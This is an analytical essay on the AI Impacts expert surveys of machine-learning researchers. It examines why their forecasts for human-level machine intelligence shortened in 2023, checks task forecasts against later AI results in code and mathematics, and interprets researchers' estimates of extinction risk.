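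The test leaves out the half of respondents who used the fixed-years framing. Their 2023 forecast for HLMI was 34 years, or 2057. Grace and colleagues point out that even this was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast, which was for 2060. They do not report the 2022 forecast for fixed years alone, but that framing has given later dates in every edition, so its 2022 date must have been later than 2060. The fixed-years date therefore moved at least three years earlier, and probably more.

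### New venues and new people

Apart from chance, the 2023 respondents might have differed from the 2022 respondents because AI Impacts recruited from four additional venues. If authors at the new venues expected HLMI much sooner, the forecast date would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

Of the people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 had published only at the new venues. The two groups' HLMI forecasts differed by a quarter of a year, and their FAOL forecasts by 6.3 years. Even if the new group gave the earlier dates in both cases, removing it would move the combined HLMI date by only about a tenth of a year and the FAOL date by less than three years. The new venues therefore explain almost none of either shift. The two groups also gave similar answers on nearly everything else. Among the other milestones, their forecasts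 differed by more than seven months only for mastering every Atari game (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

This comparison can't show whether the mix of people publishing at NeurIPS and ICML had changed. The 2022 survey went to people who had published there in 2021, and the 2023 survey to people who had published there in 2022. Because the field was growing fast, many of the second group were probably newcomers, and some may have joined because they expected rapid progress. In the 2023 data, time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts, which is some evidence that newcomers didn't cause the shift. But only 208 people gave usable answers about their time in the field, and newcomers in 2022 may differ from earlier newcomers in more than experience.

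A change in where respondents studied can't account for the shift either. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Even if their share of the sample had risen from zero in 2022 to 100% in 2023, that would explain only 11 of the 13 years. A more realistic rise of ten percentage points would move the date by about one year.

### Changes in running the survey

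AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that it can accurately report changes over time because the questions have stayed almost identical. Accurate comparisons do require identical wording, but other parts of the procedure changed in 2023.

The share of respondents who finished the survey rose from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. This could have distorted the comparison if people with long forecasts were more likely to drop out in one year than in the other. But 62% of respondents gave usable HLMI answers in each year, and 27% in 2022 and 28% in 2023 gave usable FAOL answers. This suggests that most people who dropped out in 2022 left after the timing questions, so the difference in completion probably had little effect on the forecast dates.

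AI Impacts offered everyone $50 to answer the 2023 survey. This may not have been the first year it offered some people money. Its account of the 2022 survey mentions no payment, but Grace later wrote in the comments on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results that the team had tried offering $100 "last year", apparently meaning the 2022 survey. She said the offer had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

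Payment could explain the shift only if it attracted people who expected HLMI soon. It seems more likely to attract people with little interest in the subject, and there is no clear reason why they would give earlier dates. Comparing the paid and unpaid pilot groups' forecasts could test this, but AI Impacts has not published such a comparison.

Suppose some researchers in a field put the 50% chance of HLMI 10 years away and the rest put it 100 years away, with the same curves as Ana and Ben earlier. The averaged curve reaches 50% after 37 years if 39% of respondents hold the short view, and after 24 years if 53% do. For the forecast to come 13 years earlier with no change of opinion, the response rate of researchers with the short view, relative to that of the others, would have to rise by a factor of about 1.7.

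A difference in response that large is not impossible, but it is larger than any the team measured between groups in 2023, such as men and women or academia and industry. One commenter on AI Impacts' announcement, discussing the survey's answers about risk, thought people with one opinion could plausibly be 1.5 times as likely to respond as people with another, but would have been surprised by a factor of two. The commenter added that non-response matters less for tracking how a community's views change. This is right if the bias is the same in both editions, because it then largely cancels out, but not if ChatGPT changed which researchers wanted to take a survey about the future of AI.

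The effect of question order is harder to judge. AI Impacts says that it made "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" but reports no test of their effect. Order may well matter in this survey, judging by the questions about occupations. But the HLMI and FAOL groups answered different questions about timing, and both groups' forecasts shortened by about a third, so the new order could explain the change only if it affected both groups in nearly the same proportion. AI Impacts could easily have tested this by giving a few hundred people the 2022 order and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

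Two changes in the data would have made the 2023 forecast later, so they cannot explain why it came earlier. The analysts entered "never" as a larger number than in 2022, and more respondents misread the fixed-years question in a way that makes the date later. Improvements to the code and data cleaning cannot explain the difference either, because they shifted the 2022 date only slightly, according to Grace and colleagues.

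### The events of 2022 and 2023

With these explanations weakened, it is most likely that many researchers changed their minds, and new AI systems gave them plenty of reason to. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost four months after the 2022 survey closed, and GPT-4 in March 2023. Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude also appeared before the 2023 survey.

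Two open letters drew wide attention in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about extinction. Grace and colleagues list these events as background, along with the first moves towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union, but do not say that any of these caused the shift.

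The timing supports the explanation that events changed the forecast, since the date had barely moved in six years and then fell sharply in just over one. The changes across the repeated tasks also support it to some extent. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the expected wait shortened by six years for an AI that could write a bestseller and by five for one that could give good answers to questions without settled answers, and both tasks are close to what chatbots do. Forecasts for driving trucks, assembling LEGO and playing StarCraft hardly moved. However, the forecast for a robot winning a street race also moved three and a half years earlier, though chatbots had done little to make that more likely.

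Progress in language models can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI published GPT-3, a large language model that could already write passable prose, in 2020, yet in 2022 researchers still gave the same HLMI date as in 2016. Perhaps later systems had improved enough to change researchers' minds, or perhaps daily use persuaded them when reading papers had not.

The open letters look like a weaker explanation than the new systems. If they had made researchers more alarmed, or led more of the alarmed ones to take part, respondents should have rated the risks higher. Instead, the share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 48% to 38%, and the median answers about an intelligence explosion stayed the same. The letters may still have made short forecasts more respectable, because well-known researchers had signed them.

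The survey data can't separate these causes. Every respondent in 2023 had lived through the same events, so there is no comparison group that missed ChatGPT. There are also only two measurements, one before these events and one after. The forecast date might have started moving earlier in September 2022, before ChatGPT, or only after GPT-4. Surveys every few months could have shown when the change began. It would also have helped to ask respondents whether they had changed their forecast in the past year, and why.

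How much weight to give the new date depends on why the forecasts changed. If researchers had tried the new systems and found that they could do things thought to be decades away, the shift is evidence about the technology. If they were following the public mood, it is weaker evidence about the technology, and a later disappointment could reverse it. The share of respondents who said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there rose only from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, while the expected wait for HLMI shortened by a third. This suggests that many respondents were reacting to more than what they had seen in their own area. But the question covers a respondent's whole time in the area, so one remarkable year might not change many answers.

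### What other forecasters expected

A quirk in AI Impacts' procedure is a less likely explanation if other forecasters also moved toward earlier dates. In 2023, the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was 2039, according to Grace and colleagues. In 2025, the median was 2031. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043 in 2023.

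These figures show that forecasters' dates moved earlier after 2023, but they don't cover the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues give no Metaculus date for the summer of 2022. The forecasters were already giving earlier dates than the 2022 survey. The researchers' 2023 forecast moved closer to those dates but was still later, at 2047.

The two groups also forecast different events. A system could count as generally intelligent on Metaculus without being better and cheaper than people at every task, so HLMI should come later. A gap of a few years between the dates therefore does not necessarily mean that the groups disagree. It is safer to compare the direction in which the forecasts moved than to compare the dates.

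*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that forecasts from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have moved in the same direction, and treats agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one of them. This agreement is persuasive evidence that the survey picked up a real change in opinion, but weaker evidence that the new dates are right. Forecasters on Metaculus and researchers at NeurIPS saw the same product launches, read much of the same commentary, and could read each other's forecasts, so their forecasts would agree even if they had all overreacted to ChatGPT.

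### A large shift for HLMI and a small one for tasks

The forecasts for narrow tasks moved much less than those for HLMI. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the date for a 50% chance moved an average of 1.0 year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Grace and colleagues give a standard error of 0.18 for the average, but their published standard deviation of 2.0 would give about 0.35 for 32 tasks. Even with the larger figure, the average shift is nearly three times its standard error.

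The shift is even smaller in the fixed-probabilities answers. The trimmed differences for the 32 tasks average 1.6 years, and a little over one year of that is the time between the surveys. So in that framing, the typical task date came forward by about half a year, while the HLMI date came forward by about 11 years.

Part of this contrast arises because respondents thought most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so those dates could not move much earlier. If a task was forecast to be eight years away in 2022, and the remaining forecast wait then shrank by a third, as it did for HLMI, its date would move only about two years earlier. The task dates actually moved one year earlier on average, about half the change that a proportional shortening would have produced.

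The remaining difference could still be coherent. HLMI requires machines to master every task, including the many that the survey doesn't list. A researcher might already have expected AI to transcribe speech and write essays soon, but have doubted that any one approach would work for every task. Seeing a single system write code, answer questions and summarise contracts could remove much of that doubt while hardly changing the forecasts for tasks that already seemed close.

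But the forecast for the most distant of the repeated tasks, proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, did not move closer. In the fixed-probabilities framing, its trimmed mean wait changed by less than a month, though the interval for that change runs from about seven years shorter to seven years longer. The 2023 combined forecast for theorems was 22 years, two years less than for HLMI. If the combined forecast for theorems also stayed about the same, the gap between theorems and HLMI shrank from about sixteen years in the 2022 survey to two in the 2023 survey. Either respondents had stopped expecting obstacles beyond the tasks on the list, or they answered the HLMI question without thinking about the list.

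Some evidence supports the second possibility. In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between respondents' forecasts for particular tasks and their forecasts for human-level AI. Each respondent saw only three tasks, which makes a correlation harder to detect, but some connection should appear if people based their general forecast on specific ones. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that 15 had moved later by the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the forecast for HLMI had moved earlier.

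The 13-year shift probably reflects a change in researchers' general impression of AI more than revised forecasts for individual tasks. Such an impression can be well founded, because experts often know more than they can break down into parts. But the 2047 date does not follow from the respondents' more detailed forecasts.

### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts reports separate samples from each edition, so it can show that the average forecast changed but not that any individual changed their mind. Surveying the same people twice would distinguish changes of mind from changes in who responded.

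A panel would also measure change more precisely. If individual answers have variance σ², and each of two separate samples has n people, the variance of the difference between their averages is 2σ²/n. If the same n people answer both times, it is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, where ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. With ρ = 0.8, a panel of 100 people is as precise as two separate samples of 500 each. The gain is large because so much of the variation in these forecasts comes from lasting differences between people, which cancel out when each person's two answers are compared.

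In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey, and 84 replied. They could match 49 of them to their earlier HLMI answers, with the same definition and framing both times. For these 49 people, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

The change was slightly larger than the 13-year shift in 2023, but it was not statistically significant. It may be noise, since the panel had only 49 people and their forecasts ranged over a century. If the change was real, newcomers with earlier dates would have had to offset the earlier respondents' shift to later dates, because the overall date in 2022 was almost the same as in 2016. The exception would be if the earlier respondents had changed their minds again by 2022.

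The 49 respondents were not fully representative of the 2016 group. Only 14% of those who replied to the follow-up had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. Respondents from Asia tend to give earlier dates, so this probably made the panel's dates later in both years. It matters less for the change between the two years, but it could distort that too if researchers from Asia had revised their forecasts differently from the others.

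Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of authors in 2019, and their best-known result comes from this group: a 50% chance of "human-level machine intelligence" by 2060. This result isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, because both the question and the method of combining answers were different. The new sample estimated when machines will be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition leaves out up to a tenth of tasks and doesn't require machines to be cheaper. The different method of combining answers gives 2058 for the 2016 data instead of 2061.

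Zhang and colleagues interpreted the small move from 2058 to 2060 as a sign that opinion was stable, but the 2019 target was easier, so stable opinions should have produced an earlier date. The result can't show whether researchers had become somewhat more cautious, which would fit the panel's later date, or had paid little attention to the difference between the definitions.

AI Impacts' own panel in 2022 drew on everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey. Its results appear neither on AI Impacts' page about the 2022 survey nor in either version of the later paper. If people had replied at the same rate as in 2019, the panel would have had about 200 members, enough for a much better test than the 49 allowed.

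Those results would show whether the forecasts of older and newer researchers moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022 while the overall date stayed steady. They would not explain the 2023 shift, because the panel answered before ChatGPT existed. To study that shift, AI Impacts would need to compare the answers of people who responded in both 2022 and 2023. Some people probably did, since anyone who published at NeurIPS or ICML in both 2021 and 2022 could have received both invitations. Grace and colleagues report no such comparison.

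## Checking the forecasts for particular tasks and jobs

It is too early to judge the 2047 forecast for HLMI, but the forecast dates for some narrower milestones have passed. In the abstract of the 2016 survey's paper, Grace and colleagues listed six milestones. Three were tasks: translating languages (2024), writing school essays (2026) and writing a bestseller (2049). The other three were jobs: truck driver (2027), retail salesperson (2031) and surgeon (2053). Each date is the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%.

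"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" introduced the list as activities in which AI would "outperform humans", but some of the questions required less than that. The translation only had to be about as good as that of someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. The essay had to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors, and the book had to be good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. The standard for the three jobs was much higher, because machines had to do the whole occupation better and more cheaply than people. This difference in standards partly explains the gap between the forecasts of 2024 for translation and 2053 for surgery.

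Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, 33 of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and that building a payment site and fine-tuning a language model would reach that chance by 2028. The six exceptions were working out the equations that govern a virtual world (2035), replicating a machine learning study (2035), wiring a house (2040), carrying out a machine learning study and writing the paper (2042), proving publishable theorems (2045) and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics (2050). In the preprint, they wrote "all but four" in one place but listed all six. Four of the six were new in 2023, so 30 of the 32 older tasks met the ten-year threshold, up from 20 in 2016.

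Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for surgery, retail and truck driving than respondents in 2016 had. The date for truck driving moved from 2027 to about 2035, judging by its place in the 2025 paper's chart. AI researcher was the only one of the four jobs to move earlier, but respondents still thought it was far away. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI could do that job by 2033.

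### Why most task dates moved later after 2016

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier, but of the 18 tasks compared with 2016, 15 had moved later. The 2016 team asked about 32 tasks, but its main chart showed only the 18 that it could describe accurately with a short label. The later paper probably compares the same 18.

Leaving out 14 tasks doesn't seem to have created the pattern. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the essayist Alexander, lists the median answers for all 32 tasks in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. By these medians, 27 tasks moved later and five moved earlier, which is similar to the pattern in the averaged curves that Grace and colleagues use. Among the 18 tasks in the chart, the three that moved earlier were publishable theorems (by 29 years), the Putnam competition (by 24) and the bestseller (by 14).

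The forecast dates moved later during six years of fast progress, which is odd. Alexander suggests that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right more than they work out a date. A researcher who says "six years" to mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless will answer 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. The median shift was three years, half of the six years that every date would have moved if respondents had simply given the same number of years again.

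Round numbers account for some of that. In 2016, the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, and in 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 of them. Eight tasks went from ten years to five, among them transcribing speech and assembling LEGO. Their dates moved from 2026 to 2027, so they count as later, although respondents now expected them in half as many years. A tally of tasks that moved later counts these the same as poker, whose date moved eight years later.

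The 2022 survey still asked when AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, which Alexander counts as meeting the task. The median forecast for this task was 2019 in the 2016 survey, but respondents in 2022 expected it in 2027. Even if all of them had known about Pluribus and answered "zero years", the forecast would have moved from 2019 to 2022. Once a task's forecast year had passed, its forecast could only move later, whether or not AI had achieved the task. This applied to at least three of the 18 tasks, namely poker, Angry Birds and laundry.

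Researchers were right to push back their forecasts for some tasks. Anyone who had expected a laundry-folding robot by 2021 and had not seen one in 2022, for example, should have replaced that date with a later one. Robots and game-playing programs fell short of expectations more often than language models did, and most of the 18 tasks in the chart that involve games or robots moved several years later. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues found that several near-term forecasts had moved earlier since 2016, which also counts against the idea that researchers always postpone.

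### How the early forecasts scored

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts for all 32 tasks in the 2016 survey in February 2023, using the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that respondents had expected about nine. AI had done better than they expected at writing text and code, and worse at games and robotics.

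Levermore measured accuracy on individual tasks with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave for each task and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21. Making all their timelines 1.5 times as long worsened the score, and so did shortening them by the same factor. Levermore concluded that they had done "a fairly good job".

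That is right about the overall pace but overstates how well respondents predicted individual tasks. They expected AI to achieve nine of the 32 tasks, an average chance of 28% per task. A forecaster who gave every task a 28% chance would have scored about 0.22. The respondents had a good sense of how much AI would achieve by 2023 but little idea which tasks those would be. Levermore's method may understate their skill, since it rounds probabilities down to the nearest one that respondents were asked about. For example, a task with a 10% chance by year three and 50% by year ten counts as 10% in year five.

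Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts similarly and the 2022 forecasts much more harshly. By Alexander's count, ChatGPT, released a few months after the 2022 survey closed, achieved five more tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to achieve tasks was barely correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order. Alexander also notes that every wrong forecast in the 2022 survey put AI's progress too late. But the earliest median date in that survey was 2024, and Alexander was writing in 2023, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. The more damaging evidence is that respondents gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as grouping unfamiliar objects and playing championship poker.

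### Judging four tasks by their full wording

Charts and headlines reduce each task to a few words, which are seldom enough to decide whether AI has met it. The full description often contains a condition that the short label leaves out. A task also counts as met once it is "feasible", meaning that a top lab could achieve it in under a year. A public demonstration therefore shows that a task is feasible, and suggests that it became so some time earlier, but a task can be feasible without one.

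| Task | 50% year in the 2016 survey | 50% year in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 2024 | 2025 |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | By 2033 |
| Publishable theorems | 2059 | 2045 |
| Long-standing open problem | Not asked | 2050 |

**Simple Python code.** The system must write "concise, efficient, human-readable" Python for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. It is "given only" a specification of what counts as a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Alexander says AI met this milestone in 2021, while 80,000 Hours says it was possibly met in 2023 and definitely by 2024.

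The phrase "given only" is ambiguous. Public code contains thousands of copies of quicksort, so a language model trained on it can recognise the examples and reproduce a program from its training data. That counts if the phrase refers only to what the user types in. If it also covers what the model learned in training, the system would have to work out the algorithm from the examples alone, a much harder task that few people would call "simple Python code". On the first reading, the ordinary one, AI achieved this task at least a year before the 2016 forecast of 2024, or three years before it if Alexander is right. The 2022 respondents' forecast, about 2027, was further off.

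For the **Putnam competition** task, a machine must "perform as well as the best human entrants" in an undergraduate mathematics contest whose questions have known answers. In 2016 the combined forecast was 33.8 years. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Grace and colleagues mention this as a sign of how quickly AI was improving at competition mathematics, but silver is below the level of the best entrants, and the Olympiad is a different contest.

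By the end of 2026, OpenAI's models were proving conjectures that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades, as the next case describes. A lab with such models could surely get one to match the best undergraduates on questions with known answers within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires. The task was therefore almost certainly feasible about 24 years before the date forecast in the 2016 survey. The 2022 and 2023 respondents came much closer, with forecasts more than fifteen years earlier than the 2016 one.

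In 2016, **proving publishable theorems** had the most distant forecast of the 32 tasks, at 43.4 years. The system must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in today's top mathematics journals, "including generating the theorems to prove".

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, explains that the model worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. OpenAI (October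 2026) published it, with a version that a computer can check, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

Together these results meet most of the description. Working from a single prompt is close to full autonomy. Getting results on 372 of 4,000 problems, or about 9%, can reasonably count as routine, since any mathematician who made progress on that share of open problems would be famous. Many of the 372 results may be too minor for a top journal, but the local smoothing proof certainly isn't.

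The last clause is in doubt because people chose the problems, so the model was mostly proving statements that others had already thought worth proving. Where it made progress without a full solution, it must have decided for itself what partial result to state. That goes some way towards generating theorems, but it is not the same as coming up with a question that other mathematicians will care about. A strict judge would say that by October 2026 AI had met every condition except this one, 33 years before the date forecast in the 2016 survey and 19 years before the one in the 2023 survey.

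The 2023 survey added the task of solving **a long-standing open problem**. The system gets a list of unsolved problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and must solve one "without more input from humans". The forecast was 27 years, or 2050.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is one of the Millennium Prize problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported the result. The proof came in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

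AI has helped to solve one of the hardest problems on the list that the question gives as its example. The only condition this result doesn't meet is the one about human input, because Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

For most of the problems in OpenAI's October manuscripts, by contrast, the model had one prompt and no further help, as the task requires, but an open problem isn't necessarily a long-standing one of the kind that gets onto such lists. No single result here clearly meets every condition of the task. Still, a lab with models like these could very probably get one to solve a listed problem unaided within a year. By the survey's definition, the task was therefore feasible by the end of 2026, about 24 years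 ahead of the forecast.

### What a few cases can and cannot show

Researchers' forecasts for mathematics were wrong by decades in 2023 as well as in 2016. The 2023 respondents had used ChatGPT and GPT-4, but they still expected AI to take another 22 years to prove publishable theorems.

A 50% year still leaves some chance that AI will do the task earlier. In 2016 the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group gave publishable theorems a 10% chance within ten years, or by 2026. If AI managed it in 2026, that was an unlikely outcome, but one in ten outcomes given a 10% chance should happen. The same group gave the Putnam competition a 10% chance within 15 years, or by 2031, so they thought success by 2026 was even less likely. If the two tasks were unrelated, the chance of both arriving by 2026 would have been below 1%. But a system that is good enough for one will probably soon be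 good enough for the other, so the two misses are better treated as a single large mistake about mathematics than as two separate mistakes.

All four cases also come from code and mathematics, where AI has been strongest. Forecasts for some other tasks were too optimistic. In 2016, respondents were 90% confident that AI would beat the best human players of Angry Birds by 2022, but both Levermore and Alexander found in 2023 that it had not. Respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2021, and that did not happen by then either. A few selected tasks can therefore make AI researchers look too optimistic or, as with the Riemann hypothesis, far too cautious. Finding out whether the forecasts lean one way overall would require judging all the tasks by the same rules, including the dull ones whose results nobody announces.

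Even a complete scoring of these forecasts would give limited evidence about HLMI. Levermore points out that accuracy over a few years may not carry over to forecasts for several decades. HLMI also requires AI to do every task, so AI can reach a milestone in mathematics 24 years earlier than forecast without HLMI arriving any sooner, if another task, such as wiring a house, still delays it.

The 2023 forecasts got the order wrong for mathematics. They put solving a long-standing open problem three years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but AI solved one when there was still plenty of ordinary work that no machine could do.

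## Reading the answers on risk, benefit and safety research

Readers can't check a 5% chance of human extinction by waiting for a date to pass, as they can with a forecast about folding laundry or proving theorems. The best available test of the answers about risk is therefore whether respondents stay consistent when the question changes. They are consistent enough to show that most of them take the danger seriously, but not consistent enough to support a single figure.

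### How good or bad HLMI would be

Respondents answered the question about HLMI's long-run value by dividing 100% probability among five outcomes. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, counted 355 answers in the 2016 edition, and both later editions received more.

| Outcome | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
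| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 10% | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 14% | 9% |

In every edition, respondents on average gave the two good outcomes more probability than the two bad ones. In 2023 the totals were 52% and 27%, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

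Many researchers who were optimistic overall still had serious worries. Grace and colleagues report that 48% of the optimists in the 2023 survey gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, while 59% of the pessimists gave the best outcome at least a 5% chance. Dividing researchers into optimists and "doomers" therefore leaves out much of what they said.

Respondents' hope about AI seems to have halved after 2016 when measured by the median answer, but barely changed when measured by the mean. Their fear seems to have stayed the same by the median, while by the mean it rose by half and then fell back.

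### Median, mean and share giving at least 10%

Suppose ten people give the worst outcome probabilities of 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 40%. Their median is 5%, their mean is 8.9%, and four of the ten gave at least 10%. The real 2023 results were close to this, with a median of 5%, a mean of 9%, and 38% of respondents giving at least 10%. Two small changes to the ten answers show what affects each figure.

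| | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten answers | 5% | 8.9% | 40% |
| The person at 40% moves to 90% | 5% | 13.9% | 40% |
| Both people at 5% move to 10% | 10% | 9.9% | 60% |

One person becoming alarmed raises the mean by five points without changing the other two numbers, while a slight change by two people in the middle doubles the median and hardly affects the mean. Because people often answer 5%, 10% or 20%, a median tends to stay the same for years and then jump. That is probably why the median for "extremely good" halved between 2016 and 2022 although the mean fell by only three points.

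The original ten answers could support a headline of "5%", "9%" or "four in ten researchers", but not "5% of researchers expect extinction", because nobody in the example thinks the worst outcome is more likely than not. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) warns against this misreading.

The median describes a typical researcher better than the mean does. But the 2047 date for HLMI comes from averaging everyone's probabilities, so the matching figure for risk is the mean. Quoting that date beside the 5% median risk mixes two kinds of average.

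A share also depends on whether it includes people who answered exactly 10%. In the example, four people gave at least 10% but only two gave more than 10%. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results on extinction. One of those results is 51%, for a question with a median answer of 10%. If 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would have been higher too, so "at least" must be correct.

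### Whether researchers became more or less worried

The mean probability given to the worst outcome rose from 9% to 14% between 2016 and 2022, largely because of a very worried minority. By Grace's count, the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%. If 6% of respondents had raised their estimate from 5% to 70%, that alone would have raised the mean by about four points. A quarter of the 2022 respondents gave the worst outcome no chance.

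In 2023 the mean fell back to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. That ten-point drop is about four times its standard error, so sampling error is a poor explanation. Dropouts are a better explanation, since about a quarter of the 2022 respondents never answered this question, compared with 3% in 2023. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to finish a survey about its future.

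Answers to the direct questions about extinction show no similar fall. The mean answer to the broadest question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The 2022 group was small, so the true change could be about four points in either direction, but a fall as large as the one in answers to the HLMI question is unlikely. So the evidence that researchers became less worried in 2023 is weak.

### Asking about extinction directly

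"Extremely bad" could cover disasters that people survive. The extinction questions were instead about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording also covers outcomes in which people survive but have no say in their future. The table gives the answers to each version.

| Cause and time limit | Edition | Answers | Median | Mean | At least 10% |
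|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | Not reported |
| "Future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | Not reported |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

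The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. At face value, this means respondents put almost nine-tenths of the risk before 2123. That fits their date of 2047 for HLMI much better than their date of 2116 for full automation of labor.

Grace and colleagues point out that the medians for the extinction questions are close to the 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes in the HLMI question, and suggest that respondents to the HLMI question mostly had extinction or something similar in mind. The means fit this explanation less well. Extinction is only one of the extremely bad outcomes, and the HLMI question also assumed that HLMI would arrive, so answers to it should be at least about as high as those about extinction. But its mean was 9%, against 14% to 19% for the extinction questions.

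The question format may explain why the means for the extinction questions are so far above the medians, though nobody has tested this. In the HLMI question, respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, which forces them to think about the alternatives. The extinction questions have only one box, so someone with no idea can write "50".

### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

If people lose control of AI and die out as a result, AI advances have caused their extinction. AI advances could also cause extinction without loss of control, for example if a group used AI it fully controlled to design a lethal virus. The probability for "future AI advances" must therefore be at least as high as the one for loss of control. But respondents gave a median of 5% for future AI advances and 10% for loss of control.

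Different random groups answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves. After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggested that the cause was either noise in the small groups or the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Under the second explanation, respondents may have given a higher probability when asked about losing control of a powerful machine because that is a familiar story with an obvious ending, while "future AI advances" suggests nothing in particular.

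The 2023 survey suggests that the wording had a real effect. It had several times as many answers, and although the medians were again the same, the means differed by 3.2 points. If the wording had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

But the effect is much smaller than a doubling. In 2023, 47% of one group and 51% of the other gave an answer of at least 10%. Because one share is just under half and the other just over, and hardly anyone chose a number between 5% and 10%, the median was 5% in the first group and 10% in the second.

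Showing respondents example odds might change their answers far more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. People who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave much lower answers. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' technical training may protect them from such large swings, but no edition of the survey has tested this by giving some respondents example odds. After the 2016 survey, AI Impacts acknowledged that the 5% might turn out to be a misuse of small probabilities.

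Karger and others also asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Unlike the Expert Survey's question, theirs left out disempowerment, so lower answers are unsurprising. But both groups answered the same question, so this can hardly explain why the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of the AI experts'.

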